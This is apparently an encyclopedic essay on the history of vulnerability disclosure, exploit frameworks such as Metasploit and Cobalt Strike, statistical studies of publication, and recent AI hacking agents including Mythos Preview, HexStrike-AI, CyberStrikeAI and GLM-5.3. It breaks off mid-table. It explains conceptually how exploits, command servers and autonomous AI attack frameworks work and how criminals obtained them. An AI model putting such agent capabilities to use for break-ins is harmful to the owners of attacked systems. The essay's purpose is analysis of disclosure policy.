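# Metasploit, Cobalt Strike and the full-disclosure debate as precedents for releasing AI hacking agents

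## The dispute over publishing flaws and attack tools

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take control of the computer that runs it. Whoever finds such a mistake has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell and when. Security researchers, software makers and system administrators have argued over that decision since the late 1980s. They have also argued over whether to release programs that use these flaws to break into computers. Professional testers run such programs with permission to check a network's defences, but criminals use them too. Most of the later argument involves Metasploit, a free collection of attack code that H.D. Moore first released in 2003, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for imitating an intruder. In 2026 the argument spread to AI models that can find flaws and write attack code by themselves.

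### From a flaw to a break-in

Suppose a small company sells a server program called Paperbox, which offices use to share documents. Its programmers set aside a fixed amount of memory for the name of each uploaded file but forgot to check the name's length. An overlong name spills into the neighbouring memory, where the program records which instruction to run next. Until the company learns of this flaw, no patch exists, and the flaw is called a *zero-day*. After publication it becomes a *known flaw*. It usually has a patch by then, but it stays dangerous because many offices have not installed the patch.

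A researcher who wants to show that the problem is real may publish a *proof of concept*, code that demonstrates how an attacker could use this particular flaw. For Paperbox it might only crash the server. An *exploit* is code or a method that uses the flaw to make the system do what its owner did not allow, for example to run a stranger's commands. The step from a demonstration to a dependable exploit can take a good deal of skilled work. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, listed the defects that he had found in almost all public exploits of the early 2000s. They relied on fixed memory addresses that suited only one version of the target, they left out how much room the attacker's code had, and they carried obsolete payloads. (The payload is the part that runs once the flaw has opened the way.)

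An *exploit framework* such as Metasploit packages many exploits behind one interface. To add Paperbox, a developer writes a module containing the code that triggers the flaw, the versions it works on and a few settings. The framework supplies the payload. A tester selects the Paperbox module, names the target, picks a payload and runs the module. The tester can swap payloads without programming and need not understand the memory error.

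Now that the hired testers control one server, they can use a *red-team tool* such as Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder inside the client's network. They leave the Paperbox server running a small program that contacts their own server from time to time to fetch instructions and return results. They use the program to look for stored passwords, move on to other machines and find out whether the client's staff notice. Cobalt Strike requires a licence, but criminals have widely used *cracked copies*, which are altered to run without one.

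An *AI hacking agent* is a language model given tools and instructions so that it can find or exploit flaws over many steps on its own. A capable one could read the Paperbox code, spot the missing check, write the exploit and continue the attack inside the network. The developer can keep the model under *restricted access*, offering it only to approved users on terms the developer can enforce. At the other extreme, the developer can release an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot monitor or recall.

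### Zardoz, Bugtraq and the case for telling everyone

Sharing flaws only with trusted people is an old idea. From 1989 to 1991, Neil Gorsuch ran a mailing list called Security Digest, better known as Zardoz after the computer that sent it out. He approved subscribers case by case, and they had to show that they administered a legitimate system. Members still disagreed about how much detail to share. According to *Underground* (Dreyfus and Assange, 1997), some wanted step-by-step "cookbook" descriptions, arguing that hackers would learn of the bugs anyway, while others wanted no more than hints in case the wrong people got hold of the list.

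In February 1990 a Melbourne hacker known as Electron broke into a computer at CSIRO, the Australian government's research organisation, using a flaw he had read about in an early issue of Zardoz. The machine held the complete Zardoz archive, which his partner Phoenix copied out through the University of Texas. Posting only hints had not helped much either, because hackers as skilled as Electron could work out the exploit from a vague posting within days, sometimes hours. Most administrators were not members and never heard of the bugs, so a hole could stay open for months or years after it was announced on the list. Dreyfus and Assange write largely from the hackers' side, but their account also gives some support to the vetting. Very few hackers in 1990 knew that Zardoz existed, and fewer could have used it properly, so the list failed against only a handful of skilled and determined people.

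The official channel for reporting flaws was CERT, a coordination centre founded in 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in reports, alerted the software's maker and published only when a fix was ready. The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier later argued in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that this arrangement gave vendors no reason to hurry, and that many flaws stayed unfixed for years.

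Scott Chasin founded the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993 to bypass such intermediaries. Anyone could join and, at first, post without a moderator's approval. The list became a centre of the movement for *full disclosure*, which meant publishing the details of a flaw to everyone as early as possible, whether or not a patch existed. *From subversives to CEOs* (Goerzen and Coleman, 2022) describes people with NASA addresses talking on the list to people from the hacker underground. Opponents said that the list helped attackers and that its pressure on vendors amounted to extortion. Chasin introduced moderation in June 1995, mainly to reduce noise, and it later also kept out stolen credit card numbers and exploits with hidden malicious code. In July 2002 Len Rose and John Cartwright opened a more lightly moderated alternative called Full Disclosure, on the principle that outsiders should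 have the same information as insiders.

Microsoft was the movement's favourite target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrative access to a Windows NT machine extract its scrambled passwords. Microsoft said this was not a security flaw. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft was hiring its former critics. Goerzen and Coleman credit years of public shaming with much of that change, but their account relies partly on interviews with the hackers who did the shaming. Another cause was the enormous damage done in 2001 by a series of computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine.

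### Culp's charge and Schneier's reply

Those worms prompted the best-known attack on full disclosure. In October 2001, Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) that researchers had given the worms' creators blueprints. He named five worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) and observed that each used a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some reused the published code, down to the file names. Culp also denied that publication had moved users to protect themselves. Patches had been available for as much as a year when the worms struck, but few people had installed them. He argued that administrators didn't need to know how a flaw worked to fix it, just as a person doesn't need to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin.

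Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor about a flaw, wait for the patch, and then publish which products were affected and what users should do, without explaining how to exploit the flaw. He applied the same standard to testing tools, and thought it better not to build one if nobody could limit its use to legitimate administrators.

The copied code is good evidence that the worm writers used what researchers had published, but weaker evidence that they would have failed without it. Culp conceded that some malicious programmers are quite smart and that worms would keep appearing. He claimed only that ending such publication would make it harder for novices to write them.

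Schneier responded in November 2001 with a model he called the window of exposure, which graphs the danger from a flaw over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when somebody writes an automatic attack tool, and falls after the patch, though never to zero. Everyone wants to shrink the area under the curve. Secrecy is meant to do this by keeping the danger low, and disclosure by shortening the period of greatest danger. Schneier judged that disclosure had worked better in practice, because vendors dismissed flaws as theoretical until someone showed them working code, and because such code was the only way to check that a patch worked.

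His view of attack tools was much closer to Culp's than his reputation suggests. He wrote that software "has the ability to separate skill from ability", so once a tool exists, anyone can use it. He called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. But he added that administrators had come to rely on security scanners and password testers that were once considered disreputable, and in doubtful cases he preferred to get the information to those who needed it.

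### Metasploit

In 2003 Moore was a penetration tester, paid by companies to break into their systems and report how he did it. "Every exploit was its own unique program", he told the podcast The Hacker's Cache in 2025. A tester who wanted an exploit to do something different after the break-in in effect had to rewrite it. Moore's idea was to "put it all in one place" and "make it safe". Metasploit 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. Version 2.0, a complete rewrite, followed in April 2004 with 19 exploits and 27 payloads, and users could combine any exploit with any payload as long as both fitted the target. Rapid7, a security company, bought the project in October 2009 and kept it open source.

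Metasploit gave testers attack code that somebody had cleaned up and checked, which mattered because public exploits were unreliable and sometimes booby-trapped. It gave the same code to people who could never have written an exploit. Moore openly wanted more people to use it. While working on version 3.0, he told Dark Reading, in *HD Moore Unplugged*, that the current version was hard to use for anyone who did not know what an exploit is, and that he wanted administrators to be able to judge for themselves whether they had to patch. But an interface simple enough for untrained administrators also helps untrained intruders, a problem Schneier had worried about two years before Metasploit existed.

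By Moore's own account, people called the first version of Metasploit a terrible idea or badly built, and the second a "crappy script kiddie tool", a script kiddie being someone who attacks systems with other people's programs. Experienced exploit writers took it for a wrapper around borrowed code. Moore replied that the team had rewritten all 19 exploits from scratch, which answers the complaint about quality but not the one about script kiddies. In Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), he recalled that many people had not considered Metasploit safe to use or, in many cases, thought it should be legal to use. He added that the project "got value out of the controversy".

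He answered the moral objection mostly by talking about vendors. He told Assured (2025) that Metasploit was inspired by his frustration with the pressure software makers put on people who disclosed flaws and published exploits. On this view, a public exploit keeps vendors honest and lets customers test a vendor's assurances for themselves. Some criminals also benefit from public exploits, which is consistent with this view.

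### Deadlines as a compromise

Most of the profession settled on *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the software's maker first and publishing after a patch or a deadline, often 90 days. Microsoft and others first called it responsible disclosure. In his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier argued that vendors treat flaws as a public-relations problem because the harm falls mainly on their customers. He thought private reporting works because publication will follow if the vendor does nothing, and called it a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

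The security engineer Marcus Ranum argued against disclosure in the same magazine. According to the magazine's notice to Bugtraq, *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007), he called it a marketing ploy that had produced a "grey-market economy in exploits". In January of that year, Rich (2007) objected in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture* that most users have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves, and must wait for the vendor whatever anyone publishes.

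In 2021 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, adopted a rule known as 90+30, which accommodates both complaints. The 90 days put pressure on the vendor to issue a patch, and the extra 30 give users time to install it. If the team reported the Paperbox flaw on 1 March, the company would have until 30 May to issue a patch. If it missed that date, Project Zero would publish the details at once. If it issued the patch on 20 April, the team would hold the details back until 20 May. If attackers were already using the flaw, the company would get seven days instead of 90.

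Moore later took a similar approach to flaws he had discovered himself. In Koziol's interview *HD Moore on Security*, conducted after Rapid7 bought Metasploit, he said that the company told the vendor first and CERT 15 days later. CERT then published after a fixed 45 days, and he usually waited another 30 before adding the exploit to Metasploit. A framework can therefore include working exploits and still follow a disclosure timetable, although the timetable does not protect an office that has not patched by the end of it.

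### What each side has to show

The arguments of the past three decades reduce to a few claims about cause and effect, any of which could be wrong.

| Claim | What one should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *For publication:* attackers already know the flaws | Attacks on a flaw start before publication and grow little after it | Attacks start, or multiply, only after publication |
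| *For publication:* vendors patch only under pressure | Patches come sooner when the vendor faces a publication date | Vendors take equally long over flaws that nobody threatens to publish |
| *For publication:* defenders need exploits to test their systems | Organisations that test with exploits close more holes, or close them sooner | Organisations that simply install every patch do as well |
| *Against:* publication arms people who could not have written the exploit | New and less skilled attackers appear, using the published code | The same groups attack as before, with code of their own |
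| *Against:* patches reach users slowly | Many systems are still open when the exploit comes out | Most systems have the patch by then |

All five can be true at once. Two criminal groups might be secretly exploiting Paperbox while its vendor acts only when threatened and a thousand customers will not patch before the autumn. Publication would hurt the two groups and help their imitators, and whether it did more good than harm would depend on numbers that neither Culp nor Schneier had. Later statistical studies tried to estimate some of these numbers.

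### The Mythos Preview decision

The argument resurfaced on 7 April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many working exploits without human guidance. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine.

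Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It followed coordinated disclosure for the flaws, describing some that already had patches and publishing only a cryptographic hash for many others. The hash is a fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

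The decision follows Culp's advice about tools that nobody can restrict to honest users, except that Anthropic had already built this one. The company wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", so the restriction, like a disclosure deadline, was meant to allow time for repairs. Unlike a deadline, it had no date. Anthropic made wider release of models of this class depend on progress with safeguards that detect and block dangerous outputs.

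Selecting who got access also brought back the problem Zardoz had with administrators who were not on its list. The April announcement invited open-source maintainers to apply for access, but it described no such route for a small commercial vendor like the maker of Paperbox. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic widened access by expanding its Cyber Verification Program. Qualifying security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer of the usual blocks on security work. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier.

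## Statistical studies: does publication increase attacks?

Schneier's window of exposure becomes a simple sum once each part of it has a number:

expected break-ins = exposed systems × daily chance of attack × days exposed

The daily chance is the chance that somebody successfully attacks one exposed system on a given day. In the Paperbox example, where all the numbers are invented, a thousand offices run the program, and the researcher who found the flaw tells only the vendor. The vendor is slow to fix it, so the average office stays exposed for 300 days. Few criminals know of the flaw, so each exposed office has a 0.01% chance of a break-in per day. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 300 = 30 break-ins.

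If the researcher publishes the details instead, more criminals learn of the flaw, and the daily chance of an attack rises fivefold. But the vendor also works faster on a fix. Whether publication makes the offices safer overall depends on how much it shortens the time they are exposed.

| Invented case | Daily chance per office | Average days exposed | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher tells only the vendor | 0.01% | 300 | 30 |
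| The researcher publishes, and offices patch quickly | 0.05% | 40 | 20 |
| The researcher publishes, and offices patch slowly | 0.05% | 100 | 50 |

The break-even point is 60 days, a fifth of the original 300. Publication does net good only if it cuts the exposure by a larger factor than it raises the attack rate. If somebody also wrote an easy Metasploit module and the rate rose tenfold, the offices would have to close the hole within 30 days on average to be no worse off.

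### Attacks before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to measure the attack rate with honeypots, decoy computers that do no real work, which makes hostile traffic easy to recognise. The data came from 14 honeypots running Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD and Windows, in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database, searched the traffic for signatures of attacks on each one, and found attacks on only 44.

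They then compared how attacks changed from one period to the next for flaws that were secret, published without a patch, or patched. They estimated that publishing a secret flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that patching an already public flaw removed 0.48. Both estimates depend on what looks like a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation counts this fall as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimated effect of publication to about 0.25 attacks a day and nearly eliminates the effect of patching.

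The paper also contains two regressions. The first compares each flaw only with itself, and the estimated effect of publication is 0.11 extra attacks a day, with a further 0.17 once a patch comes out. In the second, which accounts for the passage of time, attacks jump when a flaw becomes public and then fade, and a patch for an already public flaw reduces them. Publication increases attacks in every version, though the size of the increase varies considerably, and whether patches increase or reduce attacks depends on the model.

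Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, against 40 days when there was no patch. They concluded that attackers study patches to learn how to exploit the flaw. In 37 of the 153 cases in which a flaw drew attacks during one of the periods, nobody had published the flaw yet. Those attacks came about 250 days before publication on average. Some attackers therefore knew about flaws before they were published, as advocates of full disclosure had always said.

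A honeypot records attempted attacks on a decoy, which are weak evidence of how many real systems would have been compromised. It also misses attackers who choose their victims, because a decoy contains nothing worth stealing.

### Faster patches, earlier attacks

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to study how long vendors leave users exposed before releasing a patch. In an early version of the study, as Arora and colleagues summarise it, vendors released patches sooner when disclosure came early and responded faster to flaws that CERT disclosed. In the version published in 2010, the four researchers estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

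That strongly supports the claim that vendors respond to pressure, but the vendor's delay is only part of the exposure. Suppose that 200 of Paperbox's 300 days were the vendor's delay and the other 100 were the time customers took to install the patch. A vendor working two and a half times as fast would need 80 days, but customers would still need 100, so the total would fall only to 180 days. Publication would then do net harm if it raised the attack rate by more than about two thirds.

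Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. They compared flaws disclosed through full disclosure with flaws disclosed through coordinated disclosure (which they also call limited disclosure). Attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms after full disclosure. The difference was larger in periods with many new flaws, when security staff had to divide their attention among them.

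The total number of attacks was about the same under both regimes, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of the same 960 clients, found a slightly lower total for fully disclosed flaws. In LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra inferred that companies had protected themselves sooner against these flaws, since attackers drop a flaw when it stops working. They declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

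The same number of attacks can still lead to a different number of break-ins, because more systems are unpatched in the first week than two months later. The companies in the sample also paid an outside firm to monitor their networks, and probably reacted faster than a small office running Paperbox would. Users who react more slowly may be harmed more by attacks starting earlier than they are helped by attacks ending earlier.

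### Published code and published tools

The evidence on attack tools is thinner. In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak (2020) described part of the objection to free offensive tools as being that attackers who can download a tool don't have to pay to develop one. To map who was using such tools, Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, compiled data on 129 open-source projects and found users ranging from low-level malware gangs to elite financial criminals and state-sponsored groups (Information Security Buzz, 2020). He extracted characteristic patterns from each project's code and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples (*The OST map*). Attackers most often adopted libraries for injecting code into a running program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely, according to PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*.

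According to Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020), the aim was to illustrate how much these tools influence attackers' operations. The map shows that attackers of every skill level use them. It's much weaker evidence of influence, because a state-sponsored group that copies a free library could often have written its own. The library saves such a group some weeks of work and perhaps makes the attack harder to trace, whereas a low-level gang might have had no attack at all without it. The map cannot separate the two cases. The copying also helps defenders. Litvak used the same code patterns to find previously undetected malware campaigns.

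Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, measured how quickly exploit code becomes public and then used the code for defense. They matched 14,933 proofs of concept to 7,031 flaws. For serious flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, the first public code appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. That figure excludes flaws for which nobody published code, and it doesn't show whether attackers had waited for the code. The study also compared the timing of exploit code with that of detection rules, which are patterns that security software looks for in a system's logs. In a smaller set of 45 flaws, 37 eventually got a published rule, and for 33 of those 37 the exploit code came first, by a median of 22 days.

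The researchers built a program called Encore to close that gap. It reads a proof of concept without running it, works out which web requests and file operations the attack would cause on the victim's server, and writes rules to detect them. The rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws in logs produced with different exploit code. Most of the rules only flag a request to the vulnerable page, which an analyst then has to check. Rules for 12 of the flaws could detect the attack itself, and these stricter rules raised no false alarms on 27,081 harmless requests.

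Shoaib and colleagues found that the rules search for 136 specific values, such as a file name or a web address, and that the public descriptions of the flaws contained only five of them. If researchers published only a warning and a remedy, as Culp proposed, defenders would therefore have trouble writing the rules. But the same code reaches attackers on the same day, and Shoaib and colleagues did not measure how many attacks it enabled.

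### The Glasswing comparison

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, some software makers gained a much better way to find flaws and others did not. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses this difference to study what happens when large numbers of new flaws become public. Mosk followed 13 firms with access, the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from all its models. He also compared them with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, but followed those 26 only to the end of May because Anthropic extended access to about 150 unnamed organisations on 2 June.

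The method subtracts the change at the comparison firms from the change at the firms with access. It assumes that, without the launch, the two groups would have changed in proportion. They roughly did so before the launch, and repeating the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

**Discovery.** Microsoft published an average of about 100 flaws a month before the launch and 592 a month from June to September. Google's average rose from 70 to 671. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access published about 120% more flaws, or about 36 more per firm per month. The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. At an average firm, the number of published flaws found by its own security team rose from about four a month to 32. The median time between reserving a flaw's official number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that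 these were not old reports the firms had held back.

The Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary models. Mosk allowed for a separate effect starting in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the estimated effect of Mythos fell from 120% to about 63%. The lower estimate may be too low, because the separate effect also includes any effect Mythos had in March, when launch partners were already using it.

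Outside researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, shifted towards other vendors' products. Those who had worked only on the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' products. Part of the fall may reflect a trend that had already begun, but researchers seem to have given other software some of the attention that these firms no longer needed.

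The increase in reported flaws did not visibly slow repairs. Mosk's estimates for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors still shipped fixes for published flaws after a median of one day. However, these measures include only flaws that were fixed and published. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra publications a month. Many of the rest may not have been fixed yet.

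**Exploit code and attacks.** Mosk used four collections, including Metasploit's modules, to determine when exploit code became public, and the catalogues of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security firm VulnCheck to date attacks. The shares below are out of all the flaws that the firms with access published.

| Change at the firms with access | Against Chinese firms | Against large firms outside China |
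|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws published | up 120% | up 40% |
| Share with public exploit code within three months | no clear change | no clear change |
| Share that attackers used within one month | down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | no clear change |
| Share that attackers used within three months | no clear change | down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share that attackers were already using at publication | down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |

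The falling shares don't show that these firms' customers became safer. If a firm publishes 100 flaws one year and 200 the next, and attackers use two each year, the share halves but the firm's customers are no safer. Similarly, these firms published more flaws after the launch, but the number attackers used stayed about the same. Both before and after the launch, attackers used about 6.5 of the firms' newly published flaws a month within three months of publication. Mosk calls the result dilution, and considers the decline in the shares "suggestive rather than established".

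The extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting attacks. Writers of exploit code kept pace, so the number of flaws with public code rose by about two thirds relative to the large firms outside China. Even so, there is no sign that attackers used more flaws, which is the more interesting result for the dispute over publication. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, another published exploit often replaces an old one instead of adding to the attacks.

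There is still little evidence for this. Mosk writes that his counts rule out a doubling of attacks, which is true for all attacks within three months. But publication could only have caused attacks that began after it, and for those he estimates a fall of about 20%, with a 95% interval from a 78% fall to nearly a tripling. Only five flaws from the launch window were first attacked after publication. The Chinese group also adds little evidence, because the catalogues record attacks on Chinese products late, a median of 175 days after publication.

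It is also too early to say that defenders are finding the flaws before attackers do. If they were, the number of flaws already under attack at publication should fall, and so far it has not. Mosk expects a delay, because most of the exploits attackers used in those months predate the launch.

His results describe the effect of publishing many more flaws, usually with patches, while access to Mythos, the tool that found them, was restricted and attackers could not use it. An open release would also have changed what attackers could do.

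The steady number Mosk found may not hold for software in general, because he counted early attacks on the products of 13 unusually well-resourced firms. To take invented numbers, if the flaws published across all software doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 a year and attackers kept using 1% of them, they would be using 200 flaws instead of 100.

Mosk also warns that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, may become the bottleneck. An unpublished flaw does little harm while attackers don't know of it, but they have more time to find it the longer it goes unpatched, perhaps with a comparable model of their own.

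### Undetected attacks and missing comparisons

All these studies count only attacks that somebody recognised, and publication makes attacks easier to recognise. Suppose two criminal groups have been using the Paperbox flaw for a year. A researcher publishes it, a security company writes a detection rule, and alarms go off at dozens of offices. In the logs, the attacks appear to start after publication. Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks started earlier under full disclosure, but some of that difference may therefore be earlier detection. Arora and colleagues partly avoided the problem by searching stored traffic for attacks on flaws that became public later, but they could not do this for flaws that never became public, because no signatures exist for them. In the Glasswing study, the firms' own security teams detect some of the attacks, so the count could rise or fall with how closely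 they monitor.

Researchers also don't choose at random which flaws to publish in full. Some publish because a vendor has ignored them, and a vendor that ignores reports probably writes patches slowly and has customers who install them late. Heavy attacks on such a flaw might be due as much to the vendor as to the publication. Exploit writers likewise prefer flaws in popular products, which criminals would attack anyway. Anthropic chose its launch partners for the importance of their software. Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms can correct for lasting differences between the groups, but not for anything else that changed for only one of them in the spring of 2026.

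Studies of attack tools lack a comparison with attackers who didn't have them. Metasploit came out two months before the honeypot study ended, and everyone has been able to download it since, so no later study has a group of attackers who lacked it. Researchers can count how many intruders use a tool, as Litvak did. To learn how many would have managed without it, they need a case in which the tool became harder to get, as cracked copies of Cobalt Strike eventually did.

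## Case records: how attackers obtained Cobalt Strike and AI hacking tools

Cobalt Strike's owner sells the tool only to vetted customers, but criminals obtained it anyway, and the owner's efforts to take it back are well documented. Other developers have posted AI hacking tools for anyone to download, while Anthropic keeps control of Mythos and lets approved customers send it requests. Criminals misused these tools in different ways, and some developers could do much more about the misuse than others.

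### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra vets buyers and requires them to accept usage restrictions and export controls, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*. Criminals avoided this vetting by stealing older versions, which they cracked and traded on illegal marketplaces. Fortra then changed the program to defeat the cracking methods, but this did not affect copies already in circulation. Microsoft found ransomware gangs using those copies, as well as hackers acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran.

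The attackers who crippled Ireland's public health service in 2021 used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* describes how they tricked an employee with a phishing email and a malicious spreadsheet, then spent weeks moving through the network from hospital to hospital. By the time they demanded a ransom, they controlled more than 80% of the IT system, and an organisation of over 100,000 people had to go offline. Cobalt Strike helped them after the email had given them access, but Microsoft's account doesn't show whether they could have succeeded without it.

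Microsoft also linked cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. The link is indirect, because the attacks involved ransomware families that criminals were known to deploy with cracked copies. A gang may use Cobalt Strike against one hospital and a different tool against the next, so investigators did not necessarily find Cobalt Strike in every attack.

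On 31 March 2023 a US federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, to disrupt the servers that criminals were using with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. A cracked copy is useful only while the infected machines can reach the server that sends them instructions. The three organisations could now identify such a server and notify the internet provider, which would take it offline and cut the criminals off from their victims. Their case included copyright claims because the criminals were copying and altering Fortra's and Microsoft's code. The case did not depend on knowing who the criminals were, and Microsoft said at the time that it did not know exactly.

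In July 2024 Operation Morpheus, a three-year police investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency, flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said that it and its partners had seized more than 200 web domains, and that servers now stayed online for an average of less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

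The Record's headline described this as an 80% fall in "malicious use", but Fortra had counted copies, not attacks. Fortra said that criminals abused the tool far less often but gave no number of attacks. Some gangs may have hidden their servers better or switched to another tool, and Microsoft expected the court order to force criminals to change their tactics. As an invented example, if gangs carried out 100 break-ins a year with cracked copies and 50 with other tools before the crackdown, and 20 and 130 after it, use of Cobalt Strike would have fallen by 80%, but the total would still be 150 and hospitals would be no safer. Ruling this out would require a count of break-ins with every tool, before and after. The campaign therefore shows that an owner with a court order and police help can make a tool much scarcer eleven years after its release, but it doesn't show how many attacks that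 prevented.

### HexStrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI

HexStrike-AI appeared in 2025 as a free framework for professional testers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, a user types a vague command such as "exploit NetScaler", and the program breaks it into technical steps that AI agents carry out with more than 150 security tools. The tools can scan a target, break in, maintain access and copy out data.

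The security company Check Point's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that within hours of Hexstrike-AI's release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against three flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a network appliance, that had become public the week before. Several news outlets then wrote that attackers were abusing the tool, but the evidence was mostly forum posts. According to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, Check Point's Amit Weigman posted screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors", and Check Point based its statement that the tool made exploitation faster on those people's claims. The posts are good evidence that criminals were interested at once, but poor evidence of break-ins, because people on such forums have reasons to exaggerate.

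The evidence on CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, is stronger because it comes from investigating actual break-ins. In early 2026 a suspected Russian-speaking attacker broke into hundreds of FortiGate firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a company's network. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the threat-research company Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI running at an internet address the attacker had used to scan for vulnerable firewalls. That address had also communicated with the breached firewalls. SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that 21 addresses, including this one, ran the program between 20 January and 26 February, most of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. The other 20 could belong to attackers, testers or students.

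The attacker almost certainly had the tool, but how much it contributed to the attacks is less clear. The Hacker News wrote that the attacker used it to carry them out, while the security company NopalCyber described only an overlap between the two sets of servers. NopalCyber also noted that the attacker exploited no software flaws. The break-ins relied on login pages exposed to the internet and weak passwords without multi-factor authentication. AI let the attacker try this on a scale that would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. After getting in, the attacker used stolen passwords to move through internal networks and targeted backups, which is typical preparation for ransomware. The best-documented attack involving an openly published AI hacking tool is therefore evidence that AI saves attackers labour, not that it gives them new exploits.

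Security researcher Will Thomas says CyberStrikeAI's developer is based in China and has some ties to the Chinese government. A Russian-speaking attacker did not need to contact the developer to get the program. But both frameworks need a language model to plan the attack, and a company that hosts the model can refuse requests or close an account. Attackers can avoid that obstacle by running a capable open-weight model themselves.

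### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox test

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as...* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights (the model's parameters) for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai presented the model as a help to defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public. The weights came out later that month.

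DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares the model's scores in Z.ai's own tests with those of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Two outside groups have also assessed the model. The security company Irregular ran it through multi-stage simulated attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared it with closed models on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

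| Test | GLM-5.3 | For comparison |
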